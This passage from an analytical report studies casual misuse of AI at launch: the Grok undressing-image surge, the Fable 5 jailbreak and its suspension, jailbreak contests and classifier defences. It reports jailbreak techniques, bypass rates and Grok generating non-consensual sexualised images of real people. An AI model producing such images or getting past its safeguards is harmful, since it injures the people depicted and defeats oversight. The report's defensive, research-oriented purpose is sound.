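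Copying was common too. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), looked at 1,625 abusive requests from one hour on 7 January and found that more than half used similar or repeated wording. CIR had to search by keyword, which favours repeated wording, so the true share may be lower. Still, copying is to be expected on X, where people scrolling past a picture see the request printed directly above it. People who wanted to copy a ChatGPT jailbreak had to look for it on Reddit.

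Many people were apparently willing to do this from accounts they already used, although CIR suspected that people had opened new accounts to avoid being held responsible. Only six of the twenty most prolific accounts had joined in 2025, and several others were years old.

The best evidence on repeat users comes from Fontana and colleagues, whose data start on 19 February, after X had restricted the feature. They identified 1,526 conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image and Grok produced one. These conversations came from 839 users, or 4.2 per cent of everyone who had requested an image. Most appeared only once, but the 170 who appeared at least twice accounted for 56 per cent of the conversations, and nine users accounted for a fifth.

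One-time and repeat users therefore both mattered. If X had removed all 170 repeat users before they started, 44 per cent of the cases would have remained. The real number of one-time users is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations and may have missed other requests from people who appeared once. By then, paying subscribers had also replaced the free users of early January, and people who pay for a feature may use it more persistently.

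None of these teams asked people why they made such a picture. The counts can show that many people made one once, but not whether they stopped because they were ashamed, bored or satisfied.

### What X changed

X began by issuing warnings. On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. TechSpot reports that X also mentioned removing illegal content and permanently suspending accounts.

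X first restricted the feature by limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date this change to 8 January, while AI Forensics and Bloomberg Government date it to 9 January (time zones may explain the difference). On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the account from editing real people into revealing clothing. According to a statement quoted by DW, these applied to everyone, including subscribers. X also said it would block all users from generating such images of real people in places where the images are illegal.

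On the same day, Musk asked his followers, "Can anyone actually break Grok image moderation?" In the post, which TechSpot reproduces, he told them to reply with their results. Companies benefit from outside testing, but Musk was openly inviting curious users to attack a safeguard whose failure would put pictures of real people on a public site.

The restrictions covered Grok on X but left other routes open. The separate Grok app still let people make pictures without a subscription. CIR found that Grok's website required no login or proof of age. AI Forensics could still generate sexualised images of individuals with Grok on 20 January. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took only 15 minutes to spot two workarounds that people were already using.

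### Before and after the restrictions

Five counts cover the period from Christmas to the end of March, but they measure different things.

| Source | Dates | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% of 20,000 images |
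| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, from 525,000 images |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images that Grok fulfilled | About 3% of 50,041 conversations |

Only the two counts by AI Forensics, one of them Bouchaud's, use the same measure before and after a restriction. In these counts, the share of pictures with people in minimal attire fell from about half to less than a tenth in two weeks.

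The subscription rule doesn't fully explain this fall. It certainly reduced the number of pictures. Verified users made 22 per cent of them before the change and almost all of them afterwards, so if everyone else stopped and verified users carried on as before, the total would have dropped by 78 per cent. But charging for a tool doesn't change the share of its pictures that are sexualised unless subscribers want different pictures from everyone else. AI Forensics reasonably infers that X had introduced some other safeguards by 13 January, the day before it announced them.

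People also changed what they asked for, or Grok changed what it produced. After the mid-January measures, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Fontana and colleagues show that a rule against particular garments covers little, because many of the requests they studied combined several small changes to clothing, pose or setting, each of which could look harmless alone. They argue that a safeguard has to consider the whole conversation together with the original photograph.

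The 3 per cent from February and March may be a further improvement, but it can't be compared with the earlier percentages. Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition, and a human reviewer rejected more than 40 per cent of the conversations an AI model flagged. The researchers have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the problem had grown or shrunk.

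Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day they exceeded 6 per cent of image conversations. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said those people had not consented.

Stopping new pictures doesn't remove those already posted, and most of what Bouchaud collected was still on X at the beginning of January. An earlier audit by Qiwei and colleagues, cited by Fontana and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that victims could get much help. When the auditors reported test images as non-consensual nudity, X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images they reported for copyright infringement.

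### Eleven months of investigations

Governments reacted within days. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and on 12 January Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. On 26 January the European Commission opened a formal case into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to the site (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

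Decisions have taken much longer. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its case on 12 January, and its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still lists the case as open. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties concerning illegal content. It had found weaknesses in how X kept children away from pornography, which X then fixed, but these were not directly connected to the reports about Grok.

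Regulators also had trouble because the social network and the AI company were separate. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such cases, records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. AI Forensics describes a similar gap in the EU, where the Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's own website and apps. Someone who moved from X to the Grok website could therefore be outside both the law and the restrictions.

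An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or needed to enforce the ones it had. The surge reached its full size in nine days, so either approach would have come too late unless it had made X assess the feature before releasing it.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards, which made the model's most dangerous skills difficult to reach.

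Within two days of Fable 5's release, people were publicly claiming to have jailbroken it. Anthropic disputed the claims. At the end of June, it still knew of no universal jailbreak for the model and classed the jailbreaks reported by then as minor.

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

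The government issued the order after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, not in response to the public claims. The report described a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards so that the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. The researchers were professionals at a company that works with Anthropic on security, rather than members of the public.

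Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work and had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

The government's order implies that it took a more serious view, at least on 12 June. An official could accept all of Anthropic's results and still worry that if researchers could get past a safeguard to obtain something fairly harmless, the same method might later obtain something worse. The results are good evidence that this bypass did little harm, but they are not as good evidence about later ones, because testing weaker models on the examples in the report can't rule out a more harmful bypass.

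Either official opinion had softened by the end of the month or officials had never all agreed. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the bypass and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had every reason to stress that agreement, since it was announcing the model's return in the same post. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

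Fable 5 came back with an extra classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the system now tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also opened a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks, and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Ordinary users had no part in the Amazon report, but they lost access to the model for 19 days and then faced more false positives.

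Nobody has documented any harm from the Fable 5 bypass, yet the model was no longer available three days after its release. By contrast, Grok's account had posted millions of sexualised pictures by the time X introduced its first real restriction. This is partly because the feared harm was more serious, since a model that could help attack power grids or banks is a different kind of danger. Another reason is that Fable 5's safeguard was supposed to hold, so a bypass was news, whereas Grok on X was doing roughly what its owner had allowed.

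### Did cybercrime rise after ChatGPT's release?

The Grok counts measure Grok's own output, so there is no doubt about which tool made the pictures. Connecting a launch with harm elsewhere is much harder. Luu and Samuel (2025) tried to do this for ChatGPT in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*.

They used AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report internet addresses that have attacked or spammed them. From archived copies of the site they assembled 464 million reported addresses between January 2022 and October 2023, which gave them eleven months on either side of ChatGPT's release. They then ran an interrupted time-series analysis. This method fits a line to the weekly numbers before an event, fits another to the numbers after it, and measures whether the level jumps or the slope changes. In symbols,

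Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂D + β₃P + ε

where Y is the number of reports in a week, T is the number of weeks since the data began, D is 0 before the release and 1 after it, P is the number of weeks since the release, and ε is whatever the lines fail to explain. The jump is β₂ and the change in slope is β₃.

Reports started at about 3.9 million a week and were rising slowly before the release. They then jumped by 1.12 million a week (95 per cent confidence interval 625,000 to 1.61 million), roughly a quarter of the level just before the release. A second statistical model, which allows for similarity between consecutive weeks, gave the same estimate with a somewhat wider interval.

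After the jump, the trend turned slightly downwards. Luu and Samuel call this decline trivial because the slope changed by only 16,670 reports a week, against a jump of more than a million. But over the 47 or so weeks after the release, that change adds up to nearly 800,000, so by the end of the study reports were only about 300,000 a week above the old trend. The change in slope wasn't statistically significant, so it may not be real, but if it is, most of the effect had gone within a year.

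Luu and Samuel repeated the analysis with 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from another site, Chainabuse. Weekly reports jumped by about 722 and then appeared to keep rising. When they adjusted for the price of Bitcoin and the correlation between neighbouring weeks, the jump remained, but the continued rise was no longer statistically significant.

These jumps are hard to attribute to ChatGPT. The method counts anything else that changed at about the same time as an effect of the release, and Luu and Samuel had no control series, a similar set of figures that ChatGPT could not have affected. They note that adding one would strengthen such a study, and they urge caution about causes. An obvious rival explanation for the cryptocurrency data is the collapse of the exchange FTX less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The collapse could easily have led to both more scams and more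 people willing to report them, and the price of Bitcoin would capture only part of that effect.

The AbuseIPDB figures have a different weakness. They count reports, and organisations can connect their security systems to the site, so a few large networks joining in the same month could raise the total without any additional attacks. One attacker can also use many addresses.

The timing is also suspicious, because the model tests for an immediate change in level at the end of November 2022, when ChatGPT had just been released and most people had not tried it. Criminals would have needed time to learn what it could do, write something useful with it and put that to work, so any effect should look more like a gradual rise than a step. Luu and Samuel call ChatGPT the first commercial generative AI model, but OpenAI had already been selling access to an earlier one, GPT-3, for more than a year.

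The study is a useful record of what happened to two sets of reports around that date. It provides very little evidence about curious users, because nobody could identify them from a list of internet addresses. Showing that the launch caused the rise would require a comparison group.

### What the launches have in common

In each of these launches, someone found an unwelcome use for the system before the company had finished adjusting it. It took hours with Tay, days with Fable 5 and at most a few weeks with ChatGPT. The timing is harder to establish for Grok, because requests to undress people had been growing for weeks before the surge. Curiosity about a new product is strongest at the start, when the company also knows least about how people will use it.

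Large numbers of ordinary people joined in fastest with Tay and Grok. Both systems answered in public, where users could see what had worked for others and add to it at once. With so few launches, this only suggests that public replies speed up participation, but it fits the copying seen on jailbreak forums. A company that releases a feature into a public feed is in effect also giving users a forum for sharing what works.

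The companies' first changes were blunt. Microsoft switched Tay off, X charged for the feature but left another way to access it, and Anthropic had to cut off all its users because it couldn't tell which ones were foreign. More specific measures came later, and a company could prepare some of them before a launch, for example by deciding who can switch off one feature without taking down the whole product.

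### The launches nobody remembers

All of these launches are famous because something went wrong, so a designer who studied only cases like Tay and Grok would overestimate how often launches go wrong in the first week. Microsoft was already running XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that tens of millions of people used in China, when it released Tay, but far fewer people elsewhere have heard of XiaoIce. Companies now release new models and features every few weeks, and most of these releases never prompt anyone to count incidents.

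Fame also distorts comparisons between companies. CIR notes that ChatGPT and Google's image model Nano Banana, which have basic safeguards, were "far less visibly abused at scale" than Grok. Their safeguards may have worked better, but people also use both tools mostly in private, so outsiders would see only the pictures that somebody chose to post. Meanwhile, members of Reddit's largest jailbreak forum had been swapping ways to make Gemini undress women in photographs. Misuse on a private service could go on for months without becoming widely known, so the famous cases may understate some harms while exaggerating how fast and how large failures usually are.

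The measurements also depend on publicity. Bouchaud began collecting data on 2 January, when the story was already in the news, and had to work backwards to Christmas. Nobody had set up a count in November to show how Grok's users normally behaved.

A fairer study would choose its launches before anyone knew how they would turn out. It could take every image-editing feature that large companies release in a year and apply the same measure in the weeks before and after each release. Researchers would need the companies' records to do this. Fontana and colleagues asked X for access in late 2025 under the EU rules that let researchers request public data. X declined, so they gathered public posts through ten accounts of their own.

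## How much difficulty is enough to stop a casual attempt?

In early January 2026, a Grok user could get a sexualised picture of a stranger with one public reply. The four people who got through every question in Anthropic's chemical weapons challenge each needed at least 33 hours. Most casual users give up somewhere between these extremes, and the limited evidence suggests they do so after only a handful of failed tries. Even a safeguard that stops nearly all of them will eventually fail if enough people try, so designers also have to prevent one successful attempt from leading to thousands more.

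### The chance that somebody gets through

Suppose that N users each make k tries, and that each try has the same chance p of success. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nk)

In an invented example, a million users each make five attempts to get past a safeguard that fails once in a million attempts. The chance that somebody gets through is 99.3 per cent. A safeguard ten times as reliable would lower that to 39 per cent, which is still uncomfortable if the harm is serious.

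Failures this rare are hard to find before a launch. A tester who sends 1,000 prompts to the first safeguard has about one chance in a thousand of seeing it fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. A model's replies are partly random, so even a prompt it nearly always refuses has a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measured that chance for each prompt in a small set, worked out how the highest values grew with the number of prompts, and extended the trend. From 900 prompts they forecast the highest chance among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach, using 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the worst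 cases in the rest.

In the invented example, a factor of ten separates 99.3 per cent from 39 per cent, so these forecasts are only a rough guide. Jones and colleagues also had a language model write their prompts and assumed that people would send the same kinds of prompts after the launch. That assumption fails when somebody posts a new jailbreak and others start pasting it.

The formula also assumes that tries are independent, and that assumption fails for the same reason. If 100,000 people paste the same text, their tries mostly succeed or fail together, so they amount to far fewer than 100,000 separate tests of the safeguard. The formula then overstates the chance that anybody gets through. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the safeguard has no flaw, and that otherwise each try has a two-in-a-million chance of success. The average chance per try is still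 one in a million, but the chance of at least one success falls from 99.3 per cent to about 50 per cent.

But copying can increase the number of successes. With independent tries, the invented crowd should expect only five, but a single posted method can produce far more. The formula therefore overstates the chance of a first success and greatly understates the damage that follows.

Designers have more control over copied jailbreaks than over the first success. In a second invented example, people paste a newly posted jailbreak 2,000 times a day and it works 60 per cent of the time, which makes 12,000 successes over ten days. If the developer repairs the safeguard after one day, the total falls to 1,200, although the repair comes too late to prevent the first success.

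This example assumes steady interest. If a post takes weeks to spread, as the early ChatGPT jailbreaks did, a repair on the first day would prevent more than nine in ten successes. It would prevent fewer if most people made their attempts on the day of the post.

### How soon people give up

Kireyev's results suggest that a single refusal doesn't end most attempts, but people don't seem to keep going for long. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, about half of the people who had tried to get past a refusal said they had done so only once.

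The largest dataset on persistence comes from Gandalf, a public game run by the security company Lakera. Players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, and each level has different or stronger defences. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues ran a randomised version in October and November 2024. Its 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts, about 18 each.

Most players didn't get far with those 18 prompts. The game had six levels, and the first had no defences. Players solved between one and two levels on average, depending on the model and the chatbot's task, so a typical player beat the undefended level and perhaps one more. The last level combined all the defences. Between 2.9 and 6.4 per cent of the people who played it won, and all of them had already beaten every earlier level.

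People who open a puzzle game expect to fail a few times, and Gandalf gave them hints about each defence. Someone who wants a joke picture will probably stop well before the eighteenth prompt. Gandalf's players also vary widely around the average if they are anything like the people in the chat logs, where a few individuals account for much of the activity.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest with a similar split. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks. More than half of those 217 solved at least ten, and a third solved all 11. Some of the other 287 may never have opened a task, so difficulty may not explain why all of them solved nothing. People seem either to leave early or to stay for most of the contest, which helps a designer who wants to stop the first group.

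A simple calculation shows how differently the same safeguard affects these two groups. Let s be the chance that a person tries again after a failure. The person either succeeds at once, with chance p, or fails, comes back with chance s, and is in the same position as before. Their overall chance of success is therefore

p / (1 − s(1 − p))

The values of s here are invented. Suppose casual users try again after half of their failures and determined users after 98 per cent of theirs. If one try in ten works, 18 per cent of casual users eventually succeed, compared with 85 per cent of determined ones. If the developer reduces that to one try in fifty, 4 per cent of casual users and 51 per cent of determined ones succeed. The change stops most of the casual users who would have succeeded, but fewer than half of the determined ones.

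How much difficulty is enough depends on how easily people give up and how much harm each success does. Four per cent of a million casual users is still 40,000 people, which a company might accept for rude limericks but not for fake arrest photographs.

The difficulty needed to stop a casual attempt may not keep rising. Creo and colleagues argue that developers can aim for a lasting advantage over ordinary users and needn't prepare for endless escalation, although jailbreaks copied from experts could undo that advantage.

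### Classifiers with a safety margin

A classifier makes a casual attempt harder by lowering the chance that each try works. Its designers must decide which requests to block, and Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of where it set that boundary for cybersecurity requests to Fable 5. The account sorts requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that attackers and defenders need the same skill.

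| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it; writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows are legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
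| Benign use | Debugging; installing security updates; studying for a certificate | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The safety margin is mostly in the third category. Someone may keep rewording a blocked request until the classifier lets a version pass. If the classifier's line is right next to the harmful requests, the first version to pass may be harmful. With a wide margin, that version is more likely to be fairly innocent, and a casual user may be satisfied with it or give up before getting any further.

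The cost falls on people with legitimate work to do. They lose many of the low-risk requests, and the mistakes spill over into ordinary programming. An image generator with a similar margin might refuse any realistic picture of a politician with a police officer, including one of the mayor opening a new police station. (Whether such refusals also provoke people is a separate matter.)

Anthropic also says these classifiers aren't meant to stop people from cheating at computer games or getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Both are typical things to try out of curiosity. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, which is an easy way to deal with this harmless kind of boundary-testing because people have little to gain from extracting them and nobody has to be refused.

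### Testing Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to guard against help with chemical and biological weapons, among others. The company writes a list of what is allowed and forbidden, called a constitution, has Claude generate many example requests and answers from it, and trains the classifiers on those examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two tests with human attackers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system.

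| Test | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Invited testers against a prototype | 183 active participants; over 3,000 hours in two months | Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak |
| Public challenge, 3 to 10 February 2025 | 339 participants; about 3,700 hours; over 300,000 chats | Four people passed all eight questions, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak |
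| New system, published January 2026 | About 1,736 hours; 198,000 attempts | One jailbreak answered more than five of eight questions; none answered all eight in enough detail |

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a cheaper version and tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on it. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that got past Claude from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

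The classifiers held for the first five days of the public challenge, and then four people passed every question during the last two days. Some conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone faced the same target. Anthropic also paid the four winners $55,000 in total, which gave people a reason to persist.

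The challenge is not an ideal source of data on casual users, even though anyone could join. Its 339 participants spent an average of about 11 hours each, and that count includes only people who passed the first question. It leaves out anyone who failed that question and left, whose behaviour would show how soon a casual visitor gives up.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute required and the number of mistakes. In their system, a check that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a larger classifier, which classifies the question and the answer together. They ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anybody. It would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests, compared with 0.38 per cent for the 2025 version.

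The evidence that the new system is also harder to break is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, while an older system had 13 in 695,000. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts should produce three or four vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, that same rate would still produce one or none about one time in nine.

Experts can still get past the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues mention that some people outside their bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for a close predecessor of the final system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attack that got between 92 and 100 per cent of harmful biology questions past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, depending on the model. During development, Cunningham and colleagues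 also found that bugs in the surrounding systems could work as jailbreaks, in which case the attacker may need no skill.

The new system works better against casual users. Its one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, far longer than anyone would spend on a joke. But it refuses one request in 2,000 to protect a narrow subject that few people ask about. A classifier for fake photographs of politicians would probably refuse more harmless requests, because people make harmless pictures of politicians all the time and many look much like the harmful ones.

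### When the jailbroken answer is worse

Getting past a safeguard is less rewarding if the answer is poor. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much poorer it gets. It is hard to grade instructions for something dangerous, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. They define the tax as

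(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

where "before" refers to the model without the added refusals. A model that normally gets 80 questions in 100 right, and 60 when jailbroken, pays a tax of 25 per cent. In their tests some jailbreaks cost almost nothing, while the worst cost 92 per cent of the model's accuracy in mathematics.

A small trial in Anthropic's May 2025 report suggested that a jailbroken model could be less useful in practice than one without safeguards. The company gave 24 people with a science background, but no biology experience, up to 16 hours to plan a dangerous biological task. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model with an expert-built jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better. With only eight people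 in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do as badly.

Newer models have made this protection much less dependable. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that the average loss of accuracy fell from 33.1 per cent for Haiku 4.5, a small model, to 7.7 per cent for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Jailbreaks that disguised the request in code reduced accuracy the most, partly because weaker models couldn't decode it. The others reduced accuracy by less than 10 per cent on every model except Haiku. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on degraded answers when they argue that a model is safe.

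The reported result for each jailbreak is the best of ten ways of asking, so someone who pastes a prompt once would probably get a worse answer. Early experiments on a longer task, in which the model had to act and not just answer a question, also showed a 40 per cent loss for Opus 4.6.

All of these tests measured whether answers were correct, but many casual users don't need a correct answer. Someone who wants a fake picture of the mayor in handcuffs can tell at a glance whether it will fool the neighbours, and a reader of erotic fiction can judge a story just as quickly. Lower accuracy mostly hurts people following complicated instructions they can't check, and few casual users do that.

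### Weaker models and missing features

Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to the less capable Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose harmless question set off the classifier still gets an answer and has less reason to reword the question and try again. This works well for the many cybersecurity tasks that don't need the strongest model, such as finding the flaws described in the Amazon researchers' report.

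The handover does little to discourage a person who wants what only Fable 5 can do. It also requires the company to run a second model and be satisfied with that model's safeguards. And it works only if a weaker answer is a safer one. A fake arrest photograph from last year's image model could cause as much trouble as one from this year's. For pictures, a different kind of substitute makes more sense, such as a cartoon of no specific person. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people accept a substitute and how many keep trying.

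Removing a feature goes further. If an image generator couldn't produce a recognisable likeness of a real person, it would stop the woman with the joke, the angry resident and the campaign worker, at least on that service. But satirists, teachers and people who want a portrait of their grandmother would lose the feature too.

How the company removes the feature also matters. If it only instructs the model to refuse, users can try to get around that refusal like any other. Leaving the relevant material out of the training data is more thorough, and Clifford notes that OpenAI removed sexual and violent images from the data for its image generator DALL-E 3. But developers can do this only before training, so it won't help a company that discovers the problem after launch. X took a middle course with Grok by imposing partial restrictions.

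A narrower product also seems to be harder to break. Pfister and colleagues compared an open-ended chatbot with one that only summarised text and one that was supposed to talk about wizards. With each of the three models, players solved fewer levels on average against the restricted chatbots. At the final level, however, players were least likely to beat the open-ended chatbot. But the players who got that far against a restricted chatbot had already passed harder levels, so they were probably more skilled.

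### Limits on who gets in and how often

A company can stage a release by opening a product to a small group first and adding more people later. This limits how many people can copy an early jailbreak and gives the company time to fix what the first users find. A company can also stage access by capability, as Anthropic did with its split between Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The crowd formula shows that a small first stage will probably miss rare flaws. If 1,000 people make five tries each, the group has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding a flaw that appears once in 1,000 tries, but only a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one that appears once in a million. Early users are also seldom typical. Professionals who sign an agreement with the company may never ask for the silly things that the public will request in the first hour. Everyone else has to wait, including people who would have used the product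 well.

Usage limits reduce k, the number of tries each person gets. In the first invented example, cutting tries from five to two would reduce the expected number of successes from five to two, but the chance of at least one success would still be 86 per cent. A daily limit doesn't affect casual users much, because most of them stop before they reach it. It mainly slows down the few who try repeatedly, and they may open second accounts. It also restricts people who use the product heavily for ordinary work.

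Counting only suspicious requests is more precise. Clifford describes temporarily reducing a person's access after a filter has blocked them repeatedly. Pfister and colleagues simulated a stricter version on their Gandalf data, ending a session after the third blocked prompt. This would have stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that got past all of the game's defences. The successful prompts looked harmless individually, but most of the players who sent them had already had several prompts blocked.

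Pfister and colleagues applied this rule to the records after the game, so players couldn't respond to it. A real user could get around it by opening a new chat, unless the company counted blocks across chats. Harmless users whose requests look suspicious could also lose their sessions. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks one prompt in 100. A person who sends 20 prompts then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the session. If it wrongly blocks one in 20, which is quite possible for a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder, the chance is 7.5 per cent.

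Such people could instead prove who they are and get fewer restrictions. For chemical and biological topics, Anthropic already lets some customers use models without the blocking classifiers if their business requires it. Staff first check by hand that the organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its systems secure. For Fable 5, Anthropic expects to block high-risk security work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

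Verification is a strong barrier to casual misuse because hardly anyone will submit an application and wait for approval to satisfy a passing curiosity. It also lets a company keep a wide safety margin for the public without shutting out every specialist. But someone has to review the applications, and checking organisations favours people who belong to one. An honest, self-taught security researcher working alone may have trouble qualifying. Approved accounts are also worth stealing, a possibility Anthropic considered in its threat model, and the company pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys.

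### Repairing a jailbreak before it spreads

Fast repair cuts the 12,000 in the earlier example to 1,200. It stops people who later try the same jailbreak text, though not the person who discovered it. Anthropic's May 2025 report describes how this can work. Once the company has a few examples of a jailbreak, it asks a language model to write many variations and trains the classifier on those as well, so that changing a few words won't make the jailbreak work again.

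To test this, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks on its classifiers into two halves by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

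The classifier also blocked harmless users more often. On a set of advanced biology questions, the share it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Those questions are unusually close to the forbidden subject, so the rate for ordinary conversations would be far lower. But a company that hurriedly tightens its classifier after every new jailbreak, and never loosens it afterwards, could end up blocking a good deal of legitimate work.

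Retraining a classifier can take less than an hour, but the whole repair takes longer because somebody first has to notice the jailbreak, which is easier when people post it openly, and confirm that it works. In its report, Anthropic allowed 1 to 10 days for most repairs, and weeks or months for attacks that need a new kind of defence. It expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. If so, someone who looked on a random day would find one no more than a fifth of the time. Some repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped.

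According to Anthropic, the repaired classifier on Fable 5 blocks the technique it targets in over 99 per cent of cases. If a repair that good arrived after one day in the invented example, 1,200 tries would succeed on the first day and fewer than 180 over the other nine. Switching the whole model off is faster than repairing the classifier, but it also stops every legitimate user. A company can avoid that if it can send one type of request to another model while it works on the repair.

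Companies can't fix everything at once, so they need a way to set priorities. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks combines four measures into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. If a jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops at 0, even if the jailbreak is widely shared on Reddit.

That rule makes sense for cyberattacks, where an attacker who already has the same tool elsewhere gains little, but it would work poorly for the picture of the mayor. Many tools can already produce such a picture, so a jailbreak that let another tool do so would score zero, even though it might put the picture within reach of thousands of people who would never have looked for another tool. The scale also doesn't count how many people are using a jailbreak, which is one of the main things a company would want to know about casual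 misuse.

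## Do warnings, visible monitoring and account penalties deter casual misuse?

Filters and quick repairs make misuse harder. A company can also make misuse feel riskier by warning people, showing that it is watching or closing their accounts, and it can remove the excuse that they didn't know the rules. In trials on other websites, warnings persuaded a sizeable share of undecided people to turn back, but they had much less effect on people who had already decided, and some of the effects faded within weeks. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of such warnings inside an AI product, so estimates for chatbots have to come from other settings.

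### Certainty and severity

Safa, Maple and colleagues (2019), in *Deterrence and Prevention-based Model to Mitigate Information Security Insider Threats in Organisations*, separate two parts of a threat. Certainty is a person's belief that somebody will detect what they do, and severity is how harsh they expect the punishment to be. The simplest way to write the risk, R, in the rational-choice account of crime is

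R = q × L

where q is the chance they think they have of getting caught and L is what they would then lose. Somebody who values an account at £20, and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of losing it, should treat the risk as costing 2p. Doubling q or doubling L makes it 4p, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer certainty.

Criminologists who think certainty matters more than severity base this on how people behave. Someone who expects to get away with something barely thinks about the penalty, however harsh it is. Punishment also comes late, while the reward is immediate, and few people know what the penalty would be. Discovery can be unpleasant even without punishment. For a chatbot company, certainty also matters more because the penalty, L, is usually small. The most the company can normally take away is an account, and a free one takes minutes to replace.

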